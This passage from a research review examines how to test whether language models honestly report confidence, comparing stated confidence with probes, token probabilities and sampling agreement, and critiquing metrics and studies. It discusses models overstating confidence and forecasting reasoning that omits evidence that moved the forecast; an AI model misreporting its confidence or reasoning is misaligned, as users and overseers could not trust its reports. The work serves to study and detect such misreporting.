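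The success rate was also hard to predict from hidden states recorded before the answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the actual success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Probes trained to predict how difficult human students had found the same problems did much better, at 0.83 or above, so the hidden states contained a clearer signal of difficulty for people than of difficulty for the model itself.

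Training a probe to predict disagreement among the model's own sampled answers requires no answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and computed their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. They then split the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict each question's group. The trained probe needs only one hidden state per question, so it takes far less compute than sampling ten answers every time. It predicted the entropy group with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions.

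Kossen and colleagues also compared how well these entropy probes and correctness probes detect wrong answers. The two did about equally well on the kinds of questions they were trained on, but on new tasks the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. They suggest that a probe may find uncertainty more easily in the hidden states because uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness labels are "external". They also suggest that correctness probes may learn features specific to one dataset, such as a subject the model is bad at.

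Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its actual semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although its training had included no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe followed the model's uncertainty and not just the topic of the question. However, they suspect that a probe scored well on one biomedical dataset largely by recognising yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers.

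An entropy probe, like semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary rather than its confidence in one of them. A probe trained to predict sampling agreement would be better for measuring the gap between internal and stated confidence.

For either probe, the labels depend on the sampling temperature. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied EF-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Stated confidence therefore went from about 16 points below that share to about 20 points above it.

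Kale trained some probes on the outputs of other probes. The first probe is trained on correctness labels and uses the hidden state after the answer. A second probe learns to predict the first one's output from the hidden state before the answer. On factual questions, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe at the same position and 0.756 for the first probe. Kale reports that the second probe also beat an ordinary probe when each was trained on 25 examples. But the first probe had been trained on the full set of labelled questions, so the method saves computation at the time of use without reducing the number of labels needed.

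| Training target | Answer key needed for training? | What the output estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of one answer | Yes | Chance that the answer is right |
| Success rate over repeated attempts | Yes | Chance that a new attempt would be right |
| High or low semantic entropy | No | Chance that sampled answers would vary widely |
| Another correctness probe's output | Yes, for the other probe | The other probe's estimate |

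*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trains a correctness probe and an entropy probe on the same questions and combines their outputs, on the view that entropy misses some errors. This is sensible for detecting errors, but using it for an honesty check would again require an answer key, because the correctness probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong.

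### What a correctness probe has learned

A researcher needs correctness labels to train a correctness probe, but not to apply the honesty check to new questions. Using labels in training adds to the cost and also changes what a gap between internal and stated confidence can show.

A correctness probe can estimate how likely an answer is to be right even if the model has never made such an estimate. Suppose the hidden state indicates that a question is about Olympic medals, and the labels show that the model usually gets such questions wrong. The probe can combine these facts into an estimate of 30%. Similarly, a teacher who has marked thousands of exams might notice that students' handwriting gets worse when they are about to make a mistake, and learn to estimate from the handwriting alone how likely an answer is to be right. If the teacher's estimate is 40% and a student claims to be 90%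 sure, the student may still be sincere, having never noticed the handwriting.

So a gap between stated confidence and a correctness probe's estimate is a misreport only if the model withheld its own estimate. The gap could also arise because the model never used the information that the probe used.

Kale found that probes beat stated confidence after the answer in all three domains tested. Calibration error was lower by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics, and AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. Kale takes this to mean that the models encode information about confidence that they don't fully express. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models' uninformative stated confidence as a "readout failure". It cites, among other evidence, Miao and Ungar's finding that the directions for calibration and for stated confidence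 are orthogonal. That interpretation may be right, but the same results would appear if the models had no estimate of their own correctness and the probes built one from other features. Kale's comparison also favours the probes because, unlike the stated numbers, they were fitted to labelled questions from the same datasets.

Researchers use several controls to find out what a probe has learned. One is to shuffle the labels before training. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still predicts correctness on new questions, the experiment has a flaw, such as test answers leaking into the training data. But a probe that uses a shortcut, such as learning only which topics are hard, would also pass this control, because shuffling also breaks links between topic and correctness, such as the one between Olympic questions and wrong answers.

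Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a more informative baseline, a text-only classifier. It used the same correctness labels as the probe, but its only input was a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. On trivia questions like those in training, this classifier beat the probe for five of the six models (for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.852 against 0.804). Much of the probe's success could therefore have come from the question alone. On new questions about which country a city is in, the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and the text-only classifier between 0.66 and 0.71. This suggests that the hidden states hold some information about the model's own knowledge that the question does not contain.

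Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) try to measure the difference in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They take the score a predictor gets with the full hidden state, subtract the score it can get from information about the question alone, and attribute the remainder to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is only approximate, because it assumes that the two kinds of information add separately to the score. They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question. Their examples of shortcuts include recognizing subjects in which a model is weak and binary questions, on which guesses are right half the time. Faulty labels can also create shortcuts. If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks other correct answers as wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

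A model's hidden states may contain information about its own knowledge that plays no part in what the model does. One way to check is to see whether that information predicts the model's behaviour. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the probe's scores were lower when models answered "I don't know" than when they gave other wrong answers. This supports treating the score as a kind of confidence, although they had counted "I don't know" as wrong in training, which would have lowered those scores anyway. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's hidden states just before the answer predicted both its stated confidence and a calibrated confidence score, largely independently of each other. Once these two measures were taken into account, the remaining information about correctness in the hidden states barely predicted when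 the model would abstain (AUROC 0.51). A correctness probe might therefore use information that the model shows little sign of using.

### Probes on forecasting models

Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on forecasting questions that had since resolved. They gave EF-8B each question, usually with several news articles, and asked for an answer and a probability. They also told the model that a Brier score would determine its reward. A forecaster does best under this rule by stating its true estimate, so the instructions gave the model no reason to exaggerate.

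The main probe combined layer 21 hidden states from many tokens, up to a late point in the model's reasoning. On 3,020 forecasts, its calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Most of the error in stated confidence came from high-confidence forecasts. Forecasts stated with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44%.

Sarfati and colleagues describe this as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". For EF-8B, the evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). The probe's advantage was in the scale of its numbers, and anyone with the labels could have got much the same advantage by rescaling the stated numbers, for example by replacing 93% with 70%. Fitting the probe to the labels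 would do this automatically, so the advantage doesn't show that the model had an internal estimate of 70% and reported 93%. Sarfati and colleagues also appear to have picked the probe by comparing 756 combinations of layer, position and type on the same test questions, which would slightly inflate its measured performance.

The results for two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are stronger in this respect. Here the researchers chose the probes on separate validation questions.

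| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Rescaling can't change AUROC, so the GLM probes must have used information that the stated numbers lacked. That information may have been visible in the text, because the probes' input included the model's written reasoning up to the final answer, and the models sometimes drafted an answer or wrote down a probability there. Sarfati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without those cases. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 of 2,960 forecasts remained, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher than that of the stated numbers (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 remained, and the probe's advantage of 0.055 could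 have been due to chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed close to chance, and the length of the reasoning didn't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air.

They ran a similar comparison on mathematics, training probes on one set of problems and testing them on competition problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B whose training had rewarded calibrated confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. But after they rescaled the model's stated confidence using labels, its calibration error was 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143.

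#### Removing the evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether EF-8B's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. They took 354 questions and removed the news articles one at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each, they measured how far the stated probability moved and how much the reasoning changed, beyond the variation they would expect from rerunning the same prompt.

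The two were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.215). The removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and the reasoning showed no change in 107 of these (23%). They also inserted a misleading article into each of 489 prompts. The reasoning reflected this influence much more often. The model adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

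The probe's confidence tracked the stated forecasts more closely than the reasoning did. Across both experiments, the size of the change in probe confidence had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, they still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time, although probe confidence changed less than in comparable cases where the reasoning changed.

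This helps address the worry about shortcuts. The question stayed the same through each change, so if the probe had learned only which topics are hard, its output would not have changed. The actual probe may still have learned a cue from the evidence, such as whether an article seems to contain the answer. That cue would be useful, since EF-8B was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and at most 33% of the time when they didn't.

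Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, but here it checks the model's written reasoning, not its stated confidence. The test counts a success when the probe and the stated probability move together. If removing an article lowers both by 10 points, the gap between them stays the same. The experiment shows that written reasoning can omit what influenced a forecast, but it provides little evidence about whether the stated probability was sincere.

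Both numbers also seem to depend mostly on the question rather than the particular answer. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and the immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. R1's stated confidence, by contrast, was nearly uninformative before reasoning. The difference may be because training rewarded the forecasting model for stating good probabilities.

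### From checkable to uncheckable questions

To use a correctness probe on questions without an answer key, a researcher has to train it on other questions and assume that it carries over. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. EF-8B's probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two news sources outside its training data. Its calibration error was 0.064 on Sky Sports questions, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, compared with 0.178. But the probe's error on the Al Jazeera questions was about three times its error on familiar questions, which is large enough that a gap of 0.1 between the probe's estimate and stated confidence means little.

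Probes transfer less well when the subject changes more. The trivia-trained probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also worked on questions about cities, birth years and simple sums, but scored only between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Kale's second-stage probes worked on new datasets within a domain but gave inconsistent results across domains. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors tuned on one dataset did no better than chance on another, and that they failed to transfer even between similar question-answering tasks.

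Another difficulty is that some questions without an answer key may have no definite answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to mathematical problems with political value judgements, which a good method should give middling scores. Their methods included a probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and others that used no labels. No method gave clearly more confident scores to the mathematics than to the value judgements. If such a probe gives 0.95 for a contested political claim and the model states 0.5, the check would report that the model is understating its confidence, even though the model's number is more reasonable.

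Researchers can measure these failures only because they have answer keys for their test questions. Without an answer key, the probe would still give a number between 0 and 1, but users couldn't tell from that number that the probe had stopped working. It would therefore be safer to train on checkable questions as close as possible to the target questions, and to treat a gap on a subject far from the training questions as weak evidence.

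### Probes trained without labels

A probe that found the model's beliefs without an answer key would avoid both the transfer problem and the worry about outside predictors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known attempt at such a probe. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

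The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and collects the hidden state for each version. They subtract the average "Yes" state from the former and the average "No" state from the latter, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average of:

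[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The loss is 0.01 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, but 0.25 when both are 0.5 and 1.45 when both are 0.9. The probe's final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The main objection is that many features other than truth meet these conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that CCS does not optimise for knowledge. The loss can be zero for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, as long as the probe's output flips between the two versions. For instance, if a prompt mentions a character who has an opinion, "the character would agree" flips just as "this is true" does. In experiments, CCS sometimes found the character's opinion instead of the truth. The paper also found that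 CCS performs much like other label-free methods that don't use negation, which suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever feature stands out most in the hidden states.

CCS also can't determine which end of its scale means true, because a probe that gets everything backwards can have the same loss. In their tests, Canavan and colleagues chose the direction with the higher AUROC, but this requires labels, so someone without labels would need another way to choose.

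Their tests show how much the most prominent feature matters. They added irrelevant features to mathematical solutions and measured how accurately each method still picked out the correct ones. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, they asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

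*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by grouping similar hidden states and normalising each group separately, which should remove features that distinguish the groups. Canavan and colleagues tried this in part of their study and didn't think it changed their conclusions. They also tried averaging many label-free probes and combining CCS with labelled easy questions, but these helped only sometimes.

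A probe that finds the wrong feature could be worse for an honesty check than one that finds nothing. Suppose a user insists on a wrong answer and the model sincerely states a 20% probability that it is correct, but the probe has learned to track the user's opinion and outputs 0.9. The gap is −0.7, so the check would flag the model for understating its confidence when it had honestly disagreed. If the model had instead given in and stated 90%, the check would have found no gap. An entropy probe is less ambitious than CCS, but its training labels define what it is supposed to measure, and a researcher can test it on new questions by sampling more answers.

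## Computing the gap, and how large studies have found it to be

Computing one gap takes a single subtraction. Choosing how to summarise hundreds of gaps is harder, because a summary of a model's general tendency can hide the few answers that matter most for honesty.

### Four measures and a worked example

Let sᵢ be the stated confidence in answer i and cᵢ the internal reading, both between 0 and 1, for n answers. Researchers mostly use four measures, and none requires an answer key:

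- The signed gap for one answer is sᵢ − cᵢ. Its average over all the answers is the mean gap.
- The mean distance is the average of |sᵢ − cᵢ|, which ignores the direction of each gap.
- The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues is 1 minus the mean distance, if each answer makes a single assertion.
- The rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between answer i's rank by stated confidence and its rank by the internal reading. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The formula assumes that no two answers tie.

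Suppose two models answer five questions and happen to have the same internal readings.

| Question | Internal reading | Model 1 states | Gap | Model 2 states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Model 1 has a mean gap of 0.30 and a rank correlation of 1. Model 2 has a mean gap of 0.13, but its rank correlation is 0, because question E moves from last place to first and the other four each drop one place (Σdᵢ² = 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120). Model 2 therefore scores higher on faithfulness, 0.87 to 0.70, despite its lower rank correlation.

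Model 1 seems to report its confidence on a compressed scale. Its stated numbers all fall between 0.90 and 0.98, and the formula 0.86 + 0.125c reproduces each to within 0.01, so anyone who knew the formula could roughly recover the internal readings. Model 2 has one answer worth investigating, on question E. The gap there is about as large for both models, but it is unusual only for Model 2. A researcher can check for unusual gaps without labels by estimating how a model's stated confidence usually relates to its internal reading, then looking for answers that depart from the pattern. This check can't show that Model 1 is honest, though, because a model that exaggerated every answer to the same degree would produce the same pattern.

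Overstatements and understatements cancel out in the mean gap, and the mean distance doesn't show the direction of the gaps. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it would still be 1 if Model 1 had stated 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. The averages also don't show whether the disagreement is spread evenly or comes from a few answers.

One alternative is to count the answers on which the two numbers roughly agree. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within a set tolerance of sampling agreement. With a tolerance of 0.1, Model 1 would score 1 in 5 and Model 2 would score 4 in 5. This describes Model 2 well, but the score would be the same if the gap on question E were 0.11.

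### The conditional score and its baseline

Average faithfulness also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model states every answer without hedging, and its internal confidence is 0.95 on 90 answers and 0.05 on the other 10. Its average faithfulness is 0.86, although its wording never reflects its uncertainty. Yona and colleagues therefore also use a conditional score, called cMFG. They sort answers into ten equal bins by internal confidence, average faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bin scores. This model has answers in only two bins, which average 0.95 and 0.05, so its conditional score is 0.5.

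Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline because a model that always answers decisively would get that score if its internal confidence covered the whole range. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) goes further and describes 0.5 as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. This isn't true of every such strategy. A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would be 0.25 away from its internal confidence on average, so it would score 0.75. A model that chose its decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models, and a model could score in that range even if its wording were unrelated to its confidence.

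A later version, cMFG*, addresses a different problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* points out that reasoning models' internal readings often fall in a narrow range, which leaves many of the ten bins nearly empty. The new version puts the same number of answers in each bin and weights each bin by its width, so it covers only the range the model uses. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also raises the score of a model that always expresses the same confidence. If internal readings were spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9, a model that always expressed 75% confidence would score 0.925, so it seems wise to report a rank correlation alongside either version.

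### Rescaling brings the answer key back

Internal and stated confidence can be meaningfully subtracted only if they are on the same scale, and raw readings often aren't. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression* converts one token-based score to a 0-to-1 scale by dividing it by 8 and capping the result at 1. The choice of 8 was based on the range of scores in early experiments. This method requires no labels, but it makes the size of the gap partly arbitrary. For example, a raw score of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.6.

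The usual alternative is to rescale a reading until it matches accuracy. This requires an answer key, and it can create agreement between readings that are barely related. Suppose a model gets 90% of an easy set of questions right and 20% of a hard set, but states 95% confidence in every answer. Its internal reading varies within each set. Rescaling both readings separately within each set would move them towards 90% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones. Across the two sets, they would then have a strong correlation and a mean gap near zero, even though the model had stated the same confidence in every answer.

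A yes-or-no version of the comparison has the same problem. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had models mark their answers "certain" or "uncertain". To sort answers by token probability into confident and unconfident, and compare that with correctness, they needed a cutoff. They chose it using questions with known answers from each dataset, and the best cutoff varied considerably between datasets.

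### Averages agree more than single answers do

Early comparisons mainly found a weak positive correlation between internal and stated confidence. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave six models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and asked each model to rate its certainty in the answer using six labels, from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The rank correlation between these ratings and token confidence averaged 0.42 for GPT-4, was about zero for GPT-3, and ranged from −0.14 to 0.15 for two open models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. The ratings are not quite self-reports, because the prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" to reduce bias towards the model's own work.

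A single gap can mean little. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a model was asked where you would be concerned about finding a cavity, and it answered "teeth". Its token confidence was 0.69, and it rated the answer "very certain", which counts as 1.0. They class this as external overconfidence, but most people would also be very certain of that answer.

Ni and colleagues found rank correlations between token confidence and stated confidence of 0.13 to 0.38 over eight combinations of model and dataset. The correlations are low partly because the models could give only two labels, certain or uncertain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ChatGPT called 21% of its answers uncertain. Even if all of those answers had lower token confidence than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.71. The actual correlation was 0.22, but it rose to 0.95 when they sorted the questions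 into ten groups by token confidence and compared group averages. After grouping, six of the eight combinations had a correlation of at least 0.75.

Averaging removes the differences between individual answers and leaves the general trend. This is fine for describing a model, but an honesty check has to work on individual answers, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

#### Thirty models on ten tasks

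Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study of 16 base models and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used ten tasks, with at most 200 questions each. Eight of the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers and covered subjects such as grammar, paraphrase, logic and general knowledge. On these eight, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply, and the researchers took the token confidence of the chosen option as the internal reading.

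The study first averaged stated confidence and token confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt. The correlation between these averages was 0.48, but much of that was because instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both measures. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned ones. Across individual questions within each combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135, so a straight-line relationship with token confidence would account for less than 2% of the variation in stated confidence.

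Even this figure may be slightly too high, because the prompts included example confidence scores that the researchers chose partly for producing higher correlations in a search over three of the models and three of the tasks.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Mean distance from token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |

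Instruction tuning seems to have increased the distance between stated and token confidence, although the evidence is borderline. It didn't clearly weaken the correlation between them and may have strengthened it. The stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was less well calibrated. So whether instruction tuning makes reports more or less faithful depends on the measure.

The correlation also varied widely around these averages. For one base model, Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.82 over the eight tasks and two prompts. On a task about combining concepts, changing the prompt moved it from 0.44 to 0.82. Correlations tended to be higher on easier tasks, but the estimated trend was too uncertain to rely on. The clearest exception was spotting humorous misspellings of names, where the models had low accuracy but a high correlation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that internal and stated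 confidence may both have tracked how familiar the spelling looked.

The other two tasks required free-text answers, so Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy over five samples, with its sign reversed so that higher values mean more confidence. On trivia questions, the correlation with stated confidence was higher after instruction tuning in nine of the ten Llama and Mistral pairs, reaching 0.59 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On questions about a passage, most correlations were close to zero. The prompts may partly explain the base models' poor results here. They contained earlier answers with random confidence scores, and a base model that continues this pattern would also state random scores.

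### Scores bunched near the top

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to a lack of variation in the confidence scores. Their smaller base models often gave 8 or 10 as their confidence, whatever the question. Larger base models used more of the scale and had higher correlations. Larger instruction-tuned models didn't show this improvement. Their token confidence was often close to 1, so there was little variation for stated confidence to match.

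On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, Model 1 from the worked example would have to round its five stated numbers to 10, 10, 9, 9 and 9. Its rank correlation would fall from 1 to 0.87 because of the rounding alone. If it stated 9 every time, the correlation would be undefined.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues ran regressions over 363 combinations of task, model and prompt. Combinations with a wider spread of stated confidence had higher correlations and also greater distances between stated and token confidence. The relationship with distance was about four times as strong. Once the regressions accounted for the averages and spreads of the two scores, the model's family, version and type mattered less. The changes from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 fit this explanation. The average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and for the 14-billion-parameter base models the standard deviation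 of stated confidence fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points out of 10. These are associations, so they don't show that making a model use more of the scale would make its reports more faithful.

The tone of the prompt also affected stated confidence. In a test of three models, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence of praise, criticism or nonsense before the question. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token confidence:

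| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to reflect the token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Oddly, criticism, such as telling the model that its last answer was full of mistakes, made it state more confidence. Asking it to report its token probabilities made no significant difference.

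*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an extreme case of bunching. Ferdous had two models of about 2 billion parameters identify food in photographs, and degraded the photographs in various ways, such as blurring or darkening them, which made 19 conditions. The average stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its stated confidence was mostly useless for detecting errors, while token confidence usually separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.9.

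For a model like this, the gap is roughly 0.9 minus token confidence, so ranking answers by the gap is almost the same as ranking them by token confidence, and stated confidence adds almost nothing. The gap also didn't reveal the worst failure, which was on very dark photographs. Accuracy there fell from 0.99 to 0.22, but stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and token confidence by 0.06, so the gap hardly changed.

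### Three readings on five Qwen models

Stated confidence that disagrees with token confidence might still match sampling agreement or a probe. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared it with both in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, three on facts and three on mathematics. They committed to their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

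For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured how much the answers agreed. They also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the answers would vary more than usual. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the probes' output, with a rank correlation of 0.086 over all the test questions. Sampling agreement and the probes agreed moderately well in most cases, which is expected because the probes learned to predict disagreement among those samples.

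Ghosh and colleagues then calibrated each reading separately for each combination of model and question set, and the correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of this increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations, so the higher figure mainly reflects information from the answer key about which sets were hard.

#### Three ways of asking

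The low correlation with the probes might not matter much if stated confidence were stable. Ghosh and colleagues tested its stability by asking for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. They had set a rank correlation of 0.60 between formats as the minimum for treating them as the same measure.

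| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass choice | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass choice | 0.247 |

Stated confidence was 90 or above in 13,121 of the 15,000 responses. In 26.8% of these cases, the same model passed on the question when it had the choice. Under that scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that really put its chance at 90% or higher should have answered.

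A gap computed from one format may therefore not appear in another, though this doesn't settle which of the responses was sincere, if either was. Asking again in a different format would be sensible before calling a large gap a misreport.

#### What the probes added to the question's wording

The study's probes also have a weakness. Ghosh and colleagues compared them with a classifier that used only the words in the question, giving more weight to rarer words. They considered a probe useful from the first layer where its AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth they tested. On average, this layer was about 7% of the way through the model for factual questions and 28% for mathematics.

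At that layer, the probe failed to beat the text-only classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 on factual questions. The early signal may therefore reflect how obscure the questions look rather than an internal estimate of whether the model can answer them. The probe did better at later layers, and at its best layer it beat the text-only classifier in all 24 combinations. Picking the best of 21 depths favours the probe, but probably doesn't fully explain its advantage, which was often 0.1 or more.

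#### A 90-to-9 split that depends on the cutoff

Ghosh and colleagues also sorted disagreements into types, counting a confidence as high if it was above 0.5 and low otherwise. Among 831 questions, they found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high sampling agreement, and 9 of the reverse. Taken at face value, this would mean the models understated their confidence ten times as often as they overstated it.

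They explain that the cutoff produced most of this imbalance. They had calibrated stated confidence first, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the calibrated number never rose above 0.5. Those combinations could not contain a case of high stated confidence, whatever the model originally said. All 9 overstatements came from one combination, and all 90 understatements came from two others.

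Without the cutoff, stated confidence minus sampling agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The gap also showed no link to features of the question such as its length or whether it mentioned a year. The near-zero mean is weak evidence of honesty if, as seems to be the case, it comes from the calibrated scores. Calibration pulls the average of both readings towards the same accuracy, so the mean gap would be close to zero almost regardless of the confidence the models had stated. Before calibration, their stated confidence was 90 or above nearly nine times out of ten.

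### The size and direction of the gap

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show the raw gap more clearly in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five versions of each prompt, and focused on five instruction-tuned models. After each answer, they sent a separate request asking the model for its confidence.

The gap was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. The five models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token confidence and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't reverse either difference for any model.

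Token confidence was closer to the truth for all five. For Llama 3.2 3B, the calibration error was 0.085 for token confidence and 0.625 for stated confidence. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often as well calibrated as token confidence or better. Karmakar and Chatterjee observe that the worst overstatement occurs where accuracy is low and the token probabilities are spread out. A model that states a high number out of habit would be expected to show this pattern, because its stated number stays the same when its internal confidence is low. But exaggeration would also mislead users most in these cases, so the pattern doesn't distinguish habit from misreporting.

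Two practical choices affected their results. The first was whether to divide the chosen letter's probability by the total probability of all the valid letters. If a model is likely to begin its answer with a word such as "The", every letter can have a low raw probability, which inflates the gap. Switching between the raw and adjusted probabilities changed the calibration error of token confidence by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on a sentiment task, where the error was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the adjusted one.

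The other was how to handle replies without a usable number. With one version of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the sentiment questions. The problem isn't limited to the smallest models, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) got a readable number from GPT-4.1 mini on only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. A study that drops such replies measures the gap only on the questions where the model gave a readable confidence, so Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the share of readable replies for every combination of model, dataset and prompt.

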